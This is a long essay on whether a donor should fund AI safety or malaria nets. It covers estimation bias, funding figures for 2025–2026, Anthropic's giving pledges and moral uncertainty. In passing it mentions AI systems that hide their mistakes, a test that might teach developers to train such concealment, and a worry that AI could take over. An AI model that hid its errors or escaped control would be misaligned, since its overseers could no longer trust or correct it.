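Suppose ten AI safety organisations are equally good, and a donor's estimate of each has an error of 1.5 powers of ten. The organisation with the highest estimate will typically look about 200 times as good as it is. GiveWell also selects charities with high estimates, so its estimates are biased upward in the same way. But if its errors were only about a factor of two, the best-looking of ten equally good health charities would typically look about three times as good as it is.

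Choosing by instinct doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) observes that someone who compares charities informally is still choosing a favourite from uncertain options.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, was an early test of these ideas. In GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI posed enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He gave his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

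The Institute wanted to work out which goals a superintelligent AI could safely pursue. Karnofsky thought that an AI built on such a theory would have a more than 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the theory, because nobody could test it first. He preferred AI "tools" to "agents". A tool such as Google Maps works out a route and displays it, while an agent would act on its own conclusion. He also thought there was a more than 90% chance that the Institute's idea of "friendly" goals would prove meaningless or irrelevant. He concluded that the Institute's work would probably have no effect, and that any effect it did have would raise the risk of extinction.

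He was also unimpressed by the organisation. It had few notable achievements or endorsements and no clear measures of success. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it lost $118,803 to theft. He advised donors who cared about the cause to put their money in a fund until a better option appeared.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, accepted many of the complaints about how it was run. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that if a machine recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the resulting protein will work as predicted, so they need to understand how the machine chooses its answers. He added that much software already acts without human approval, from factory robots to share-trading programs. AI companies now build agents and use them in their own research, which supports Yudkowsky's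 side of the argument.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had come to take AI risk much more seriously. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* gives a longer account. He had assumed that if few experts supported the Institute, they must have strong arguments against it. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he found that most of their colleagues had not thought about the subject. He expected them to ignore or ridicule Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but it won a good deal of support, and he found the criticisms weak.

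As he learned more about the history of science and philanthropy, he also found more successes than he had expected among people who reasoned carefully but had little feedback along the way. The same year, Karnofsky called AI risk an "outstanding philanthropic opportunity" in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

None of this refutes the 2011 argument. Karnofsky still wanted to adjust rough estimates, but he had learned that the experts' silence, an important part of his prior, was much weaker evidence than he had thought.

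Karnofsky now works at Anthropic on its policy for handling dangerous AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. He is married to the company's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Holden Karnofsky*. These ties can't explain his change of mind in 2016, because Anthropic did not yet exist, but they are relevant when weighing his more recent views.

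### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Better evidence would shrink all of these adjustments. GiveWell (2011) published an exchange in which Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, admitted that nobody could say exactly what early safety tools were worth, because nobody knew when the AI they were meant for would arrive.

People who discussed the problem on a forum in 2025 gave several reasons why no organisation does for AI safety what GiveWell does for health. Anyone who tried would have to invent many of the inputs, and different choices would give very different answers. The field also changes quickly. A study of a health programme may take eight years, but a line of AI safety research can go out of fashion within a few, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one political party. They also said that the field is small and close-knit, which makes public criticism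 awkward, and that large funders have little to gain from publishing their private assessments.

Some people have tried to estimate cost-effectiveness anyway. The forecaster Nuño Sempere built cost-effectiveness models in 2021, and two people connected with Manifund, a funding platform, analysed AI safety channels on YouTube. Even costs can be hard to guess. One participant in the 2025 discussion modelled the value of a test of how AI systems treat animals, then heard from someone involved that the test had cost about a tenth of the amount assumed in the model.

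The results of AI safety work may now be easier to observe. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky lists 39 projects he would like to see and says there is now plenty of work with clear goals. A donor can find out whether a team finished a tool and whether the tool caught the faults it was meant to catch.

Even if monitoring shows that a tool works, it remains uncertain how much the tool lowers the chance of catastrophe. Suppose an error of 1.5 has two independent parts, 1 for how much useful work an organisation does and 1.1 for how much that work lowers the risk. If perfect monitoring removed the first part, the adjusted answer in the original example would rise only from 1.3 to about 1.5.

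### When safety work does harm

Powers of ten are always positive, so they can't represent a gift that makes things worse, and the donor has to allow for harm separately. If there is a 30% chance that the gift does as much harm as it was expected to do good, the expected benefit falls to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the original estimate, and each life saved costs two and a half times as much.

This can change the answer in close cases. After corrections for delay and survivors, Lifland's estimate came to $33 per life-year, less than half the $70 for nets. A 30% chance of harm raises it to about $82, more than the figure for nets. In the example above, the adjusted lead falls from 1.3 to 0.5, which makes nets twice as good. If the possible harm is more than 2.3 times the possible benefit, the project does more harm than good on average.

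Safety research could do harm by reassuring a company that its system is safe to launch. If a company has a 50% chance of launching a system that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the overall risk is 5%. Suppose researchers then find a safeguard that cuts the risk from a launch to 8%, and this makes the company confident enough to raise the chance of a launch to 70%. The overall risk is now 5.6%, slightly higher than before, even though the safeguard works.

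Safety money can also speed AI up more directly. Open Philanthropy once gave $30 million to OpenAI, which became a leading developer, and the interviewer in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* asked Karnofsky whether he regretted the grant. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Karnofsky disagrees. He thinks a leading company can lower the risk by developing cheap safeguards for its rivals to copy and by trying out rules that governments might later impose.

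Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but it affects some organisations more than others. A donor who fears this kind of harm can avoid groups whose work mainly makes AI more useful or easier to sell, and can ask any other group to say who will use its results and what those people would do without those results.

### Small chances of enormous gains

In some long-run calculations, nearly all the value comes from outcomes that the donor thinks are very unlikely. Pascal's mugging is an extreme case. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes Yudkowsky's version, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless someone hands over five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number is large enough, paying has the higher expected value. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a big enough gain is always better than a modest gain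 that is certain.

Karnofsky thought that using a prior would solve the problem of Pascal's mugger. Suppose the value of a person's actions follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and somebody claims that an action is worth *X*, with an error as large as *X*. The formula gives an adjusted value of *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so more extravagant claims deserve less attention.

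This argument works only because its bell-curve prior nearly rules out huge effects in advance. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* argues that anyone with such a prior would have to keep disbelieving a mugger who performed obvious miracles. Kaas suggests imagining a coin that always lands heads if humanity can save a vast future, and is otherwise fair. Most people would change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row. Thirty heads multiply the odds by only about a billion, so their priors can't have been as small as the argument needs.

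Yet accepting fanaticism is hard too. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain, but is repeatedly offered a swap that halves the chance of success and multiplies the lives at stake by ten. Each swap looks attractive because it multiplies the expected number of lives saved by five. After 30 swaps, the donor has given up a certain rescue for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10³⁰ people. To avoid this, the donor has to refuse one of the swaps, and it is hard to say why that one is worse than the one before.

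The journalist Dylan Matthews thought the case for AI safety relied on bets like this. He argued that nobody understands the risks well enough to tell whether a charity lowers the odds of doom by a minuscule fraction or by a vastly smaller one. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) answers that people who worry about AI risk mostly agree that such arguments are shaky, and don't depend on them. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Yudkowsky adds that a claim is not improbable merely because its consequences would be huge. Global warming, for example, affects the whole planet, but standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat.

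The AI safety field as a whole has a much larger chance of preventing extinction than a single donor does. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and Lifland assumed that $3 billion would lower the risk by 1 in 1,000. People routinely pay to avoid risks of that size. But at that rate, a $5,000 donation has about a 1 in 600 million chance of preventing extinction.

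Suppose 200,000 people could each give $5,000, or $1 billion in all. If each of them ignores any chance below one in a million, none of them gives to AI safety. Together they have turned down a 1 in 3,000 chance of saving 8.2 billion people. That is 2.7 million lives in expectation, 11 times what nets would save for the same money. A rule that gives different answers depending on whether people decide separately or together is a poor guide, so it makes more sense to judge the whole programme than one donor's share.

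A small gift to a malaria programme is also unlikely to save a life. One $6 net has about a 1 in 700 chance of averting a death. But enough nets will very likely save many children. At Lifland's price, $3 billion of AI safety work would still have a 99.9% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives.

### A gift that probably helps someone

If GiveWell's estimate is right and each death averted is independent of the others, $5,000 spent on nets has about a 70% chance of averting at least one death. Even if nets work only half as well as GiveWell thinks, the chance is 45%. Some donors value a good chance of saving someone for its own sake, and would choose it over a small chance of doing much more good, even when the small chance has a higher expected value.

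One objection is that this preference serves the donor more than the people in need. Imagine that 1,000 donors can each save one life for certain or take a separate 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000 lives. If they all choose the certain option, they save 1,000 people, but if they all take the chance, they save 10,000 on average and almost certainly more than 1,000. AI safety donors, however, are all betting on the same event, so adding donors doesn't make success nearly certain, and a cautious donor has a better case here than in the example.

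Caution about the fate of the world, by contrast, favors giving to AI safety. People buy fire insurance even though they expect to lose money on it, because they especially want to avoid the worst outcome. A donor who feels the same way about extinction should be willing to pay more to reduce its risk than the expected value of the lives at stake would justify.

Measured results are also useful to donors who don't mind risk. If nets stopped working, GiveWell could find out from surveys and move its money, while a failing AI safety programme might continue for years before anyone noticed. Karnofsky also pointed out in 2011 that if donors follow raw estimates, charities have a strong incentive to announce ambitious aims and disclose nothing that might lower their score. Even after changing his mind about AI, he thought choosing GiveWell's top charities was highly defensible for people with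 very little time to study these questions.

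## What an extra dollar does in 2026

A malaria charity might spend its first $9 million in villages beside a swamp and save 3,000 children, at $3,000 each. If the remaining villages are dry and hard to reach, its next $1 million might save only 100. The charity's average cost would be about $3,200 per life saved, but the cost for the last $1 million would be $10,000 per life.

A donor's $5,000 is marginal money because it pays for something nobody has funded yet. The gap between what an average dollar and a marginal dollar achieve may be especially wide for AI safety, where spending has risen fast. Eli Lifland's estimate of $375 per life relies on a figure from when the field was far smaller.

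### If each doubling does the same good

A common model of diminishing returns is logarithmic, which means each doubling of spending cuts the risk by the same amount. Raising spending from $100 million to $200 million a year then does as much good as raising it from $1 billion to $2 billion, which costs ten times as much.

Suppose the field spends $100 million a year. In Lifland's estimate, another $100 million a year for 30 years removes 0.1 percentage points of risk. That is one doubling kept up for 30 years, so a single year of it removes about 0.0033 points. If *k* is that amount and *S* is the year's spending, then:

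- risk removed = *k* × log₂(*S* ÷ $100 million)
- effect of the next dollar = *k* ÷ (0.69 × *S*)

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The next dollar's effect is inversely proportional to *S*, so that dollar does a fifteenth as much good in a field that spends 15 times as much.

| Where the next $1 million goes | Deaths averted | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, when the field spends $100 million a year | 3,900 | $250 |
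| AI safety, when the field spends $1.5 billion a year | 260 | $3,800 |
| Malaria nets | 244 | $4,100 |

For a donor who counts only people alive now, an extra dollar for AI safety goes from 16 times as good as a dollar for nets to about equal as the field's spending rises by $1.4 billion, from the table's first row to its second. The average cost over that $1.4 billion is about $1,300 per life saved, which hides the drop because it still looks three times as good as nets. At Gregory Lewis's price for the same relative cut in risk, nets were already ahead when the field spent $100 million.

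Diminishing returns matter much less to someone who counts a vast number of future people. Even in the least favourable row of Greaves and MacAskill's table, AI safety was 4,000 times as cost-effective as nets. If diminishing returns cut that ratio to a fifteenth, AI safety would still be more than 250 times as cost-effective.

Nobody has measured how quickly returns to AI safety spending diminish. If the benefit grew with the square root of spending, the next dollar at $1.5 billion would do about a quarter as much good as at $100 million, and saving a life would cost about $1,000. A doubling of spending may also be worth more than it was (a larger *k*), because researchers now have powerful AI systems to study and can use AI to do some of the work. But *k* would have to be 15 times larger to cancel the growth in spending.

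Research also builds on earlier research, so it may be better to count doublings of everything spent so far. A database from the funding platform Manifund tracks $3.5 billion of AI safety grants since 2007. On the assumptions in the student's career calculator, doubling all research would cut the risk by about 0.04 percentage points. If another $3.5 billion bought that doubling, it would save about 3 million of the people now alive, at roughly $1,100 each. The true cost would be higher, because the database leaves out the safety research that AI companies fund themselves, which would also have to double.

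### How much AI safety funders give

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and were likely to give in 2026, as of 1 November. By far the largest is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
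| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The 2026 total counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants of its own, and Moskovitz personally provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. But removing every overlap visible in the bulletin would lower the total by only about $50 million.

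The bigger problem is that some of the large round numbers include money for other causes. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and by the autumn its public lists and announcements accounted for a little over half of it. Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but it had not published a list by November. Longview's $200 million figure comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down, while an estimate from the summer reached about $350 million by doubling half a year's giving.

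If 30% of Coefficient Giving's money and half of Macroscopic's go elsewhere, and the OpenAI Foundation pays out only $130 million, the total falls to about $1.4 billion. So $1.5 billion is a reasonable guess for 2026, and even $1.4 billion is more than double what the same funders gave in 2025.

### How much global health has gained and lost

Governments, by contrast, are giving less. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, and several European countries cut their aid budgets. Private donors can't replace sums of that size, but they have added a great deal of funding to the programmes GiveWell favours.

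Coefficient Giving (2026) raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly double what it had given them over the previous ten years. It paid $212 million of the $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell paid the rest. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a "one-off surge" and says it made it mostly because it expects Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) and other funders to give more in future.

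AMF had a large funding gap in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a single funder closed most of it. Coefficient Giving says ten of the country's 26 provinces would otherwise have had no money for the 2027–2029 campaigns, while GiveWell puts the number at 16. Under either estimate, the next donor will be paying for nets elsewhere.

AMF may also soon have a large new source of income. When Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it now usually donates the shares to AMF, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, according to Manifund, though nobody knows what the shares will sell for.

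GiveWell's funding bar roughly indicates what the next dollar does. The bar is now 6 times GiveWell's benchmark, down from about 10 times in 2023. The grant for the Congo scored about 16 times the benchmark, at about $4,100 per death averted. If the cost of averting a death rises in proportion as the score falls, a grant at the bar averts a death for about $10,900 ($4,100 × 16 ÷ 6). A $5,000 gift that only frees GiveWell's money for such a grant would then avert about half a death, compared with 1.2 at the Congo grant's cost.

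This changes the result of the logarithmic model. At $3,800 per life, AI safety was about equal to nets at $4,100, but it saves almost three times as many lives per dollar as the health gift at $10,900. However, the AI safety gift may also just free another funder's money for that funder's least promising grant, and no AI safety funder publishes a cost-effectiveness bar like GiveWell's. Comparing one side's least promising grant with the other side's average grant would favour the side judged by its average.

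### The money from Anthropic

Both causes may soon have far more money. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what the company, its staff and its founders have promised to give away. The values below use the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

| Source | Value | How firm it is | When the money can move |
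|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has put in the shares but owns and controls the fund | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees, with the company's match | About $70 billion | Depends on each employee and on the rules of the matching scheme | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | About $118 billion | Not legally binding, and each founder can withdraw | Some after about six months, the rest within a year |

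The values change with the share price. The fund, the employees' shares and the match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and would have been worth $136 billion at $83. In October, Sataua (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price before the sale.

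The fund's shares are the firmest of the three, but they may not reach charities quickly. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a company that Anthropic wholly owns. It lists large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses, and AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem the fund might address. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* points out that the fund, unlike an American foundation, does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns.

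Little of the money Anthropic has committed so far is for bed nets or AI safety organisations. It has promised $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and similar groups. Another $200 million is for studying and dealing with AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million pays for fellows who help nonprofits use AI. The spending closest to AI safety is the $40 million it gave in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts that as policy spending, not charity.

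Even a small part of the promised wealth would greatly increase funding for AI safety. If the fund paid out 5% a year, roughly what American foundations must, it would give $3.7 billion, twice what the whole field expects in 2026. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* cites an estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If AI safety got 5% of that, its funding would double, and in the logarithmic model the next dollar would do half as much good.

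There are good reasons to expect less. The OpenAI Foundation's expected AI safety giving for 2026 is about 0.2% of the value of its stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give most of their fortunes away. Employees may put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity with no deadline for paying it out.

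In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud, and charities connected to effective altruism that had counted on grants from its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, never got them or had to return the money. Anthropic's wealth comes from a real business, so donations already made should be safe even if the share price falls. But pledged money may never arrive, so an organisation that hires staff in expectation of it is taking a risk.

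### What $5,000 can still do

A small donor can't do much by adding to a grant that Coefficient Giving would make anyway. But large funders are slow in some areas and unable or unwilling to give in others.

A donor can fund projects at an early stage. On Manifund, anyone can donate to a project directly or give to an experienced person who chooses projects for them. Manifund moved about $7 million to 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. That is roughly $42,000 each, so $5,000 would cover about an eighth of the average project's funding. Another new programme, grantmaking.ai, had $1 million to give in 2026. It received 581 applications, its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33. If all 33 were among those endorsed, funding the other 58 at the same average amount would have taken less than $2 million.

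Some of those 58 have probably found money elsewhere, since other funders are moving into small grants. BlueDot Impact had made nearly 1,200 rapid grants by November, averaging about $3,000, and takes around five days to decide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 people who can approve quick grants from a combined budget of $20 million. But the Long-Term Future Fund, which was for years the obvious choice for small AI safety donors, has closed. It shrank from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025 and shut in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts donations, but Manifund found no public record of its grants by November, so a donor would have to trust its staff's judgement.

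Politics is different because the law limits how much rich people can give to candidates. An American can give a candidate for Congress at most $7,000 for the primary and general elections together, and charitable foundations can't give to candidates at all, so someone with $5,000 can do nearly as much for one candidate directly as a billionaire can. By March 2026, Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to four candidates who support AI regulation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* About 80 people giving $5,000 each could match that.

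The contribution limit doesn't apply to independent campaign groups, and Anthropic gave one group, Public First Action, $40 million, as much as 8,000 gifts of $5,000. Nobody has a credible estimate of how much electing a sympathetic candidate lowers the risk from AI, and these gifts aren't tax-deductible. The congressional elections have just taken place, which puts much of the next opportunity two years away.

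Some groups also can't or won't take money from people with ties to AI companies. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Organisations that judge AI companies need to be independent of them. Transformer also reports a worry that the public would see groups funded by Anthropic's staff as lobbyists for its shareholders. Even a small donation from someone without such ties can help these groups stay independent and be seen as independent.

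Other groups may struggle to get the money because they oppose what the donors do. Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, doubts that much Anthropic wealth will reach MIRI or PauseAI, which want to stop or delay advanced AI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

But MIRI's side of the debate has wealthy supporters too. Jaan Tallinn, who provided $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are among the evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new programme that expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. A donor would need to check whether a particular group is short of money, since a refusal from one large funder doesn't show that it is.

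Funders may also have been right to refuse a project. Suppose ten funders examine the same harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A donor who looks for projects that others have rejected will find some neglected good ones and many bad ones, so it is worth asking the funders why they refused.

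### Give now or wait for the explosion

William MacAskill, who co-wrote *The case for strong longtermism*, has argued that large donors should invest most of their money and give it away once an intelligence explosion is under way. In a draft, he suggests they might spend about 5% of their giving budget before the end of 2029. Critics who saw the draft think the share should be closer to 30–50%.

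MacAskill expects investments in AI to earn very high returns over the next few years. He also expects money to do more once AI can fully replace human workers, because a donor could then buy enormous amounts of research at once and perhaps have a trustworthy AI run a foundation. He would still spend now on things that make later giving faster and better, and on the best current opportunities, which he estimates at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

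The critics reply that most future donors already hold their wealth in AI shares, so if those shares rise tenfold, everybody's money does too. In the critics' example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of the year's philanthropy now. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share will be 1%.

In the logarithmic model, a gift's effect depends on its size relative to everyone else's spending at the time, so waiting does more good only if the investment grows faster than the field's spending. AI safety funding was two to three times as large in 2026 as in 2025. A donor who held back $5,000 in 2025 would have needed it to grow to between $12,000 and $16,000 to do the same good a year later. Jeff Kaufman used similar reasoning in December 2025, when he said he would probably give sooner because he expected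 Anthropic's staff to start giving heavily after a share sale.

This calculation assumes that a doubling of spending is worth the same later as now, which MacAskill denies. If AI workers made each doubling five times as valuable, waiting would make sense even if the donor's share of all spending fell to a third of today's. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will still be able to use their money well once AI workers are available. The critics think that humans may have lost much of their influence by then, and that handing AI hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe sounds like letting it take over. New organisations also need time to hire, learn and earn the trust of governments, and money given later can't make up for lost time.

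MacAskill's critics also point to a difference in aims. He thinks that if humanity survives, the future could be anything from mediocre to extraordinarily good, and that steering it towards the best outcomes may matter more than preventing extinction. That view makes it attractive to wait for more knowledge and influence. But a donor who mainly wants to stop people from dying in an AI catastrophe has to act before it happens, and there may be little time if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027.

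Most of this debate doesn't matter for a gift of $5,000. MacAskill is advising people who have far more money than today's projects can use, and he agrees that some of those projects are worth funding. A small donor who can find one loses little by funding it now. Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so there is less money available for these projects before then.

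Global health donors face a similar but less dramatic question about when to give. If Coefficient Giving's surge is a one-off, GiveWell's bar may rise again in a year or two, and a gift would then avert more deaths than it does now. But if Anthropic's staff give heavily to GiveWell, the bar will fall further. Donors can't know which will happen, and children are dying of malaria while they wait.

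Two donors can also trade. One who prefers bed nets gives $5,000 to AI safety this year, and one who prefers AI safety promises to give somewhat more to nets later. Both do better by their own standards if AI safety money is scarcer before the Anthropic shares become available, health donations can wait, and the second donor keeps the promise.

### Choosing one AI safety organisation

A donor who has chosen AI safety still has to decide which group to fund. A hypothetical group might want $400,000 to build a test for whether AI systems hide their mistakes. Its supporters will think the work is important, so the donor needs to ask questions whose answers could count against it.

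1. What is the plan? The group should be able to name who would use the test and what they would do differently if a system failed it. If the work takes two years, it should also be able to explain why the result would still matter if AI can do most AI research by then.
2. What would the next $50,000 pay for? "A second engineer from March" is a useful answer. If the group already has two years of expenses in the bank, the gift may do nothing until 2029.
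3. Who else might pay? Suppose there is a 60% chance that another funder would fill the gap anyway, and that this funder's next choice is half as good. Then $5,000 does as much good as $3,500 would if nobody else were interested ($2,000 + half of $3,000). The group can say where it has applied and who has turned it down.
4. What has it finished? The donor can compare what the group promised a year ago with what exists today. For a new group, the founders' earlier work has to do instead. Praise from friends in a small field is weak evidence, while a company that changed a system because of the group's results is strong evidence.
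5. How could it do harm? The test might give a company false confidence, or show developers how to train an AI that hides its mistakes better. The donor should ask who funds the group, whether it would publish a result that embarrassed them, and who thinks the project is a bad idea. Then the donor should write to one of those critics before sending the money.

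## Giving when unsure which moral view is right

The calculations so far assume that the donor knows whose lives count, but plenty of thoughtful people don't. Suppose Maya has $5,000 to give. She thinks there is a 70% chance that some person-affecting view is right and a 30% chance that the total view is. (Philosophers call these degrees of belief credences.)

Maya agrees with Gregory Lewis about the risk of extinction and the cost of reducing it, and she assumes that AI safety work is typical. Her $5,000 would then buy these numbers of life-years.

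| | Nets | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view (70%) | 73 | 1.25 |
| Total view (30%) | 73 | 410 |

The table assumes that saving a child has no lasting effect on the size of the population. If it does have one, nets could be the better choice for Maya on both views.

### Follow the favoured view

The simplest rule is to act on the moral view that seems most likely to be right. Under this rule, Maya buys nets and never has to weigh one view's values against another's.

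But the answer depends on how she counts views. If her 70% consists of 25% for presentism, 25% for necessitarianism and 20% for an asymmetric view, the total view is her favourite at 30%. Under the same rule she now gives to AI safety, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) discusses a repair, choosing the option most likely to be right. For Maya that is nets, however she divides up her 70%. But this rule leaves out how much is at stake, so she would have to buy nets even if AI safety were a million times better on the total view and only slightly worse on the others.

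### Maximise expected value across views

Maya could instead treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather, and multiply each result by her credence in the view behind it:

- **Nets:** 73 life-years on either view
- **AI safety:** 0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 410 = about 124 life-years

She should then give to AI safety, even though she thinks it is probably the much worse gift. The two options are equally good if her credence in the total view is about 18%. If she also expects the risk of extinction to fall soon to 0.01% a century, giving to AI safety buys about 41,000 life-years on the total view, and a credence of only 0.2% is enough to justify it.

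*Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows that this pattern is general. In one example, the present generation can make a small sacrifice to lower the risk of extinction.

- Each of 7 billion people gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being, which adds up to 7 million whole lives.
- The chance of imminent extinction falls by 1 in 100,000.
- If humanity survives, it will last a million years with 7 billion new people each century, or 70 trillion people.
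- 70 trillion ÷ 100,000 = 700 million lives.

The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so someone with a credence of about 1% in the total view should accept the sacrifice. In a similar calculation by Greaves and Ord about settling other planets, a credence of about 1 in 100 million is enough.

The total view outweighs a person-affecting view because its stakes grow with the size of the future, while the stakes on a person-affecting view are limited by the number of people who count. Greaves and Ord find that the total view also outweighs several others, including the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. They note an exception for views on which a new life adds value only if its well-being is above some critical level. A 40% credence in the total view and a 10% credence in a critical level of 50 are equivalent to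 a 50% credence in a critical level of 10. If most future lives would fall below that combined level, the rule favours a smaller future.

The assumption that humanity will last a million years matters as much as the choice of moral view. At Thorstad's 20% extinction risk per century, the expected number of future people is only about 28 billion. The sacrifice would then save an expected 280,000 lives and lose 7 million, so even someone certain of the total view should refuse it.

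### Whether the views share a unit

Adding the two results assumes that a life-year is worth the same on both views. Greaves and Ord think there is a natural argument for this. The total view and presentism seem to agree about what makes a life good and to disagree only about whose lives matter. A year of life for someone alive today can therefore serve as the common unit.

That is reasonable, but neither view requires it. The right person-affecting view may give each existing person twice the importance that the total view does, in which case nets and AI safety would both score about 124 for Maya. A factor of two is tiny compared with the other uncertainties in this comparison, and nobody knows how to measure the right factor.

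Another method puts the views on the same scale by scoring the best option on each as 1 and the worst as 0. With only two gifts as options, nets score 0.7 and AI safety 0.3. The size of the future no longer affects the result, because AI safety can't score more than 1 on the total view. Greaves and Ord report that the total view can still dominate under some methods of this type, but much less easily. Some philosophers think that moral theories can't be compared at all, in which case the expected-value rule can't be applied.

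### Letting extreme theories win

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines a donor who is about to give to AMF when someone tells them about the Against Hell Foundation, which reliably converts people to a certain religion. The donor thinks the religion is almost certainly false, but if it is true, saving a soul is incomparably more valuable than saving a life. The expected-value rule implies that the donor should fund conversions instead.

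Greaves and Ord accept that some results like this count against the rule. Nobody should act on a minuscule credence that setting cats on fire for fun is good. But they think that preventing extinction is more like insuring a house. The total view has many supporters among philosophers and the alternatives all have serious problems, so an honest inquirer should probably give it at least 1% credence. Preventing extinction also isn't repugnant on the other views. Even so, they don't think it's unreasonable to reject the rule because of what it implies about extinction.

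This objection hardly applies to Maya, because her 30% credence in the total view is far from tiny. It is much stronger for a donor who gives that view only a 1% chance of being right and then learns that they should still give all their money where it recommends.

### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009) suggested that an uncertain person could imagine the competing theories as delegates in a parliament, though he called the idea a metaphor and "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord give it more definite rules. Maya's parliament would have 70 person-affecting delegates and 30 total-view delegates. The delegates can make deals before they vote, and they believe that a lottery will then choose the option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives even a small minority bargaining power. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so Maya never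 chooses an option that hardly any delegate supports.

If the delegates make no deal, they expect a 70% chance of nets and a 30% chance of AI safety. That lottery is worth about 51 life-years on the person-affecting view and 174 on the total view. Suppose a third charity, perhaps one that prepares for pandemics, would buy 55 life-years on the person-affecting view and 200 on the total view. Both groups prefer it to the lottery and should vote for it. Under the expected-value rule it scores only about 99, so Maya would still choose AI safety.

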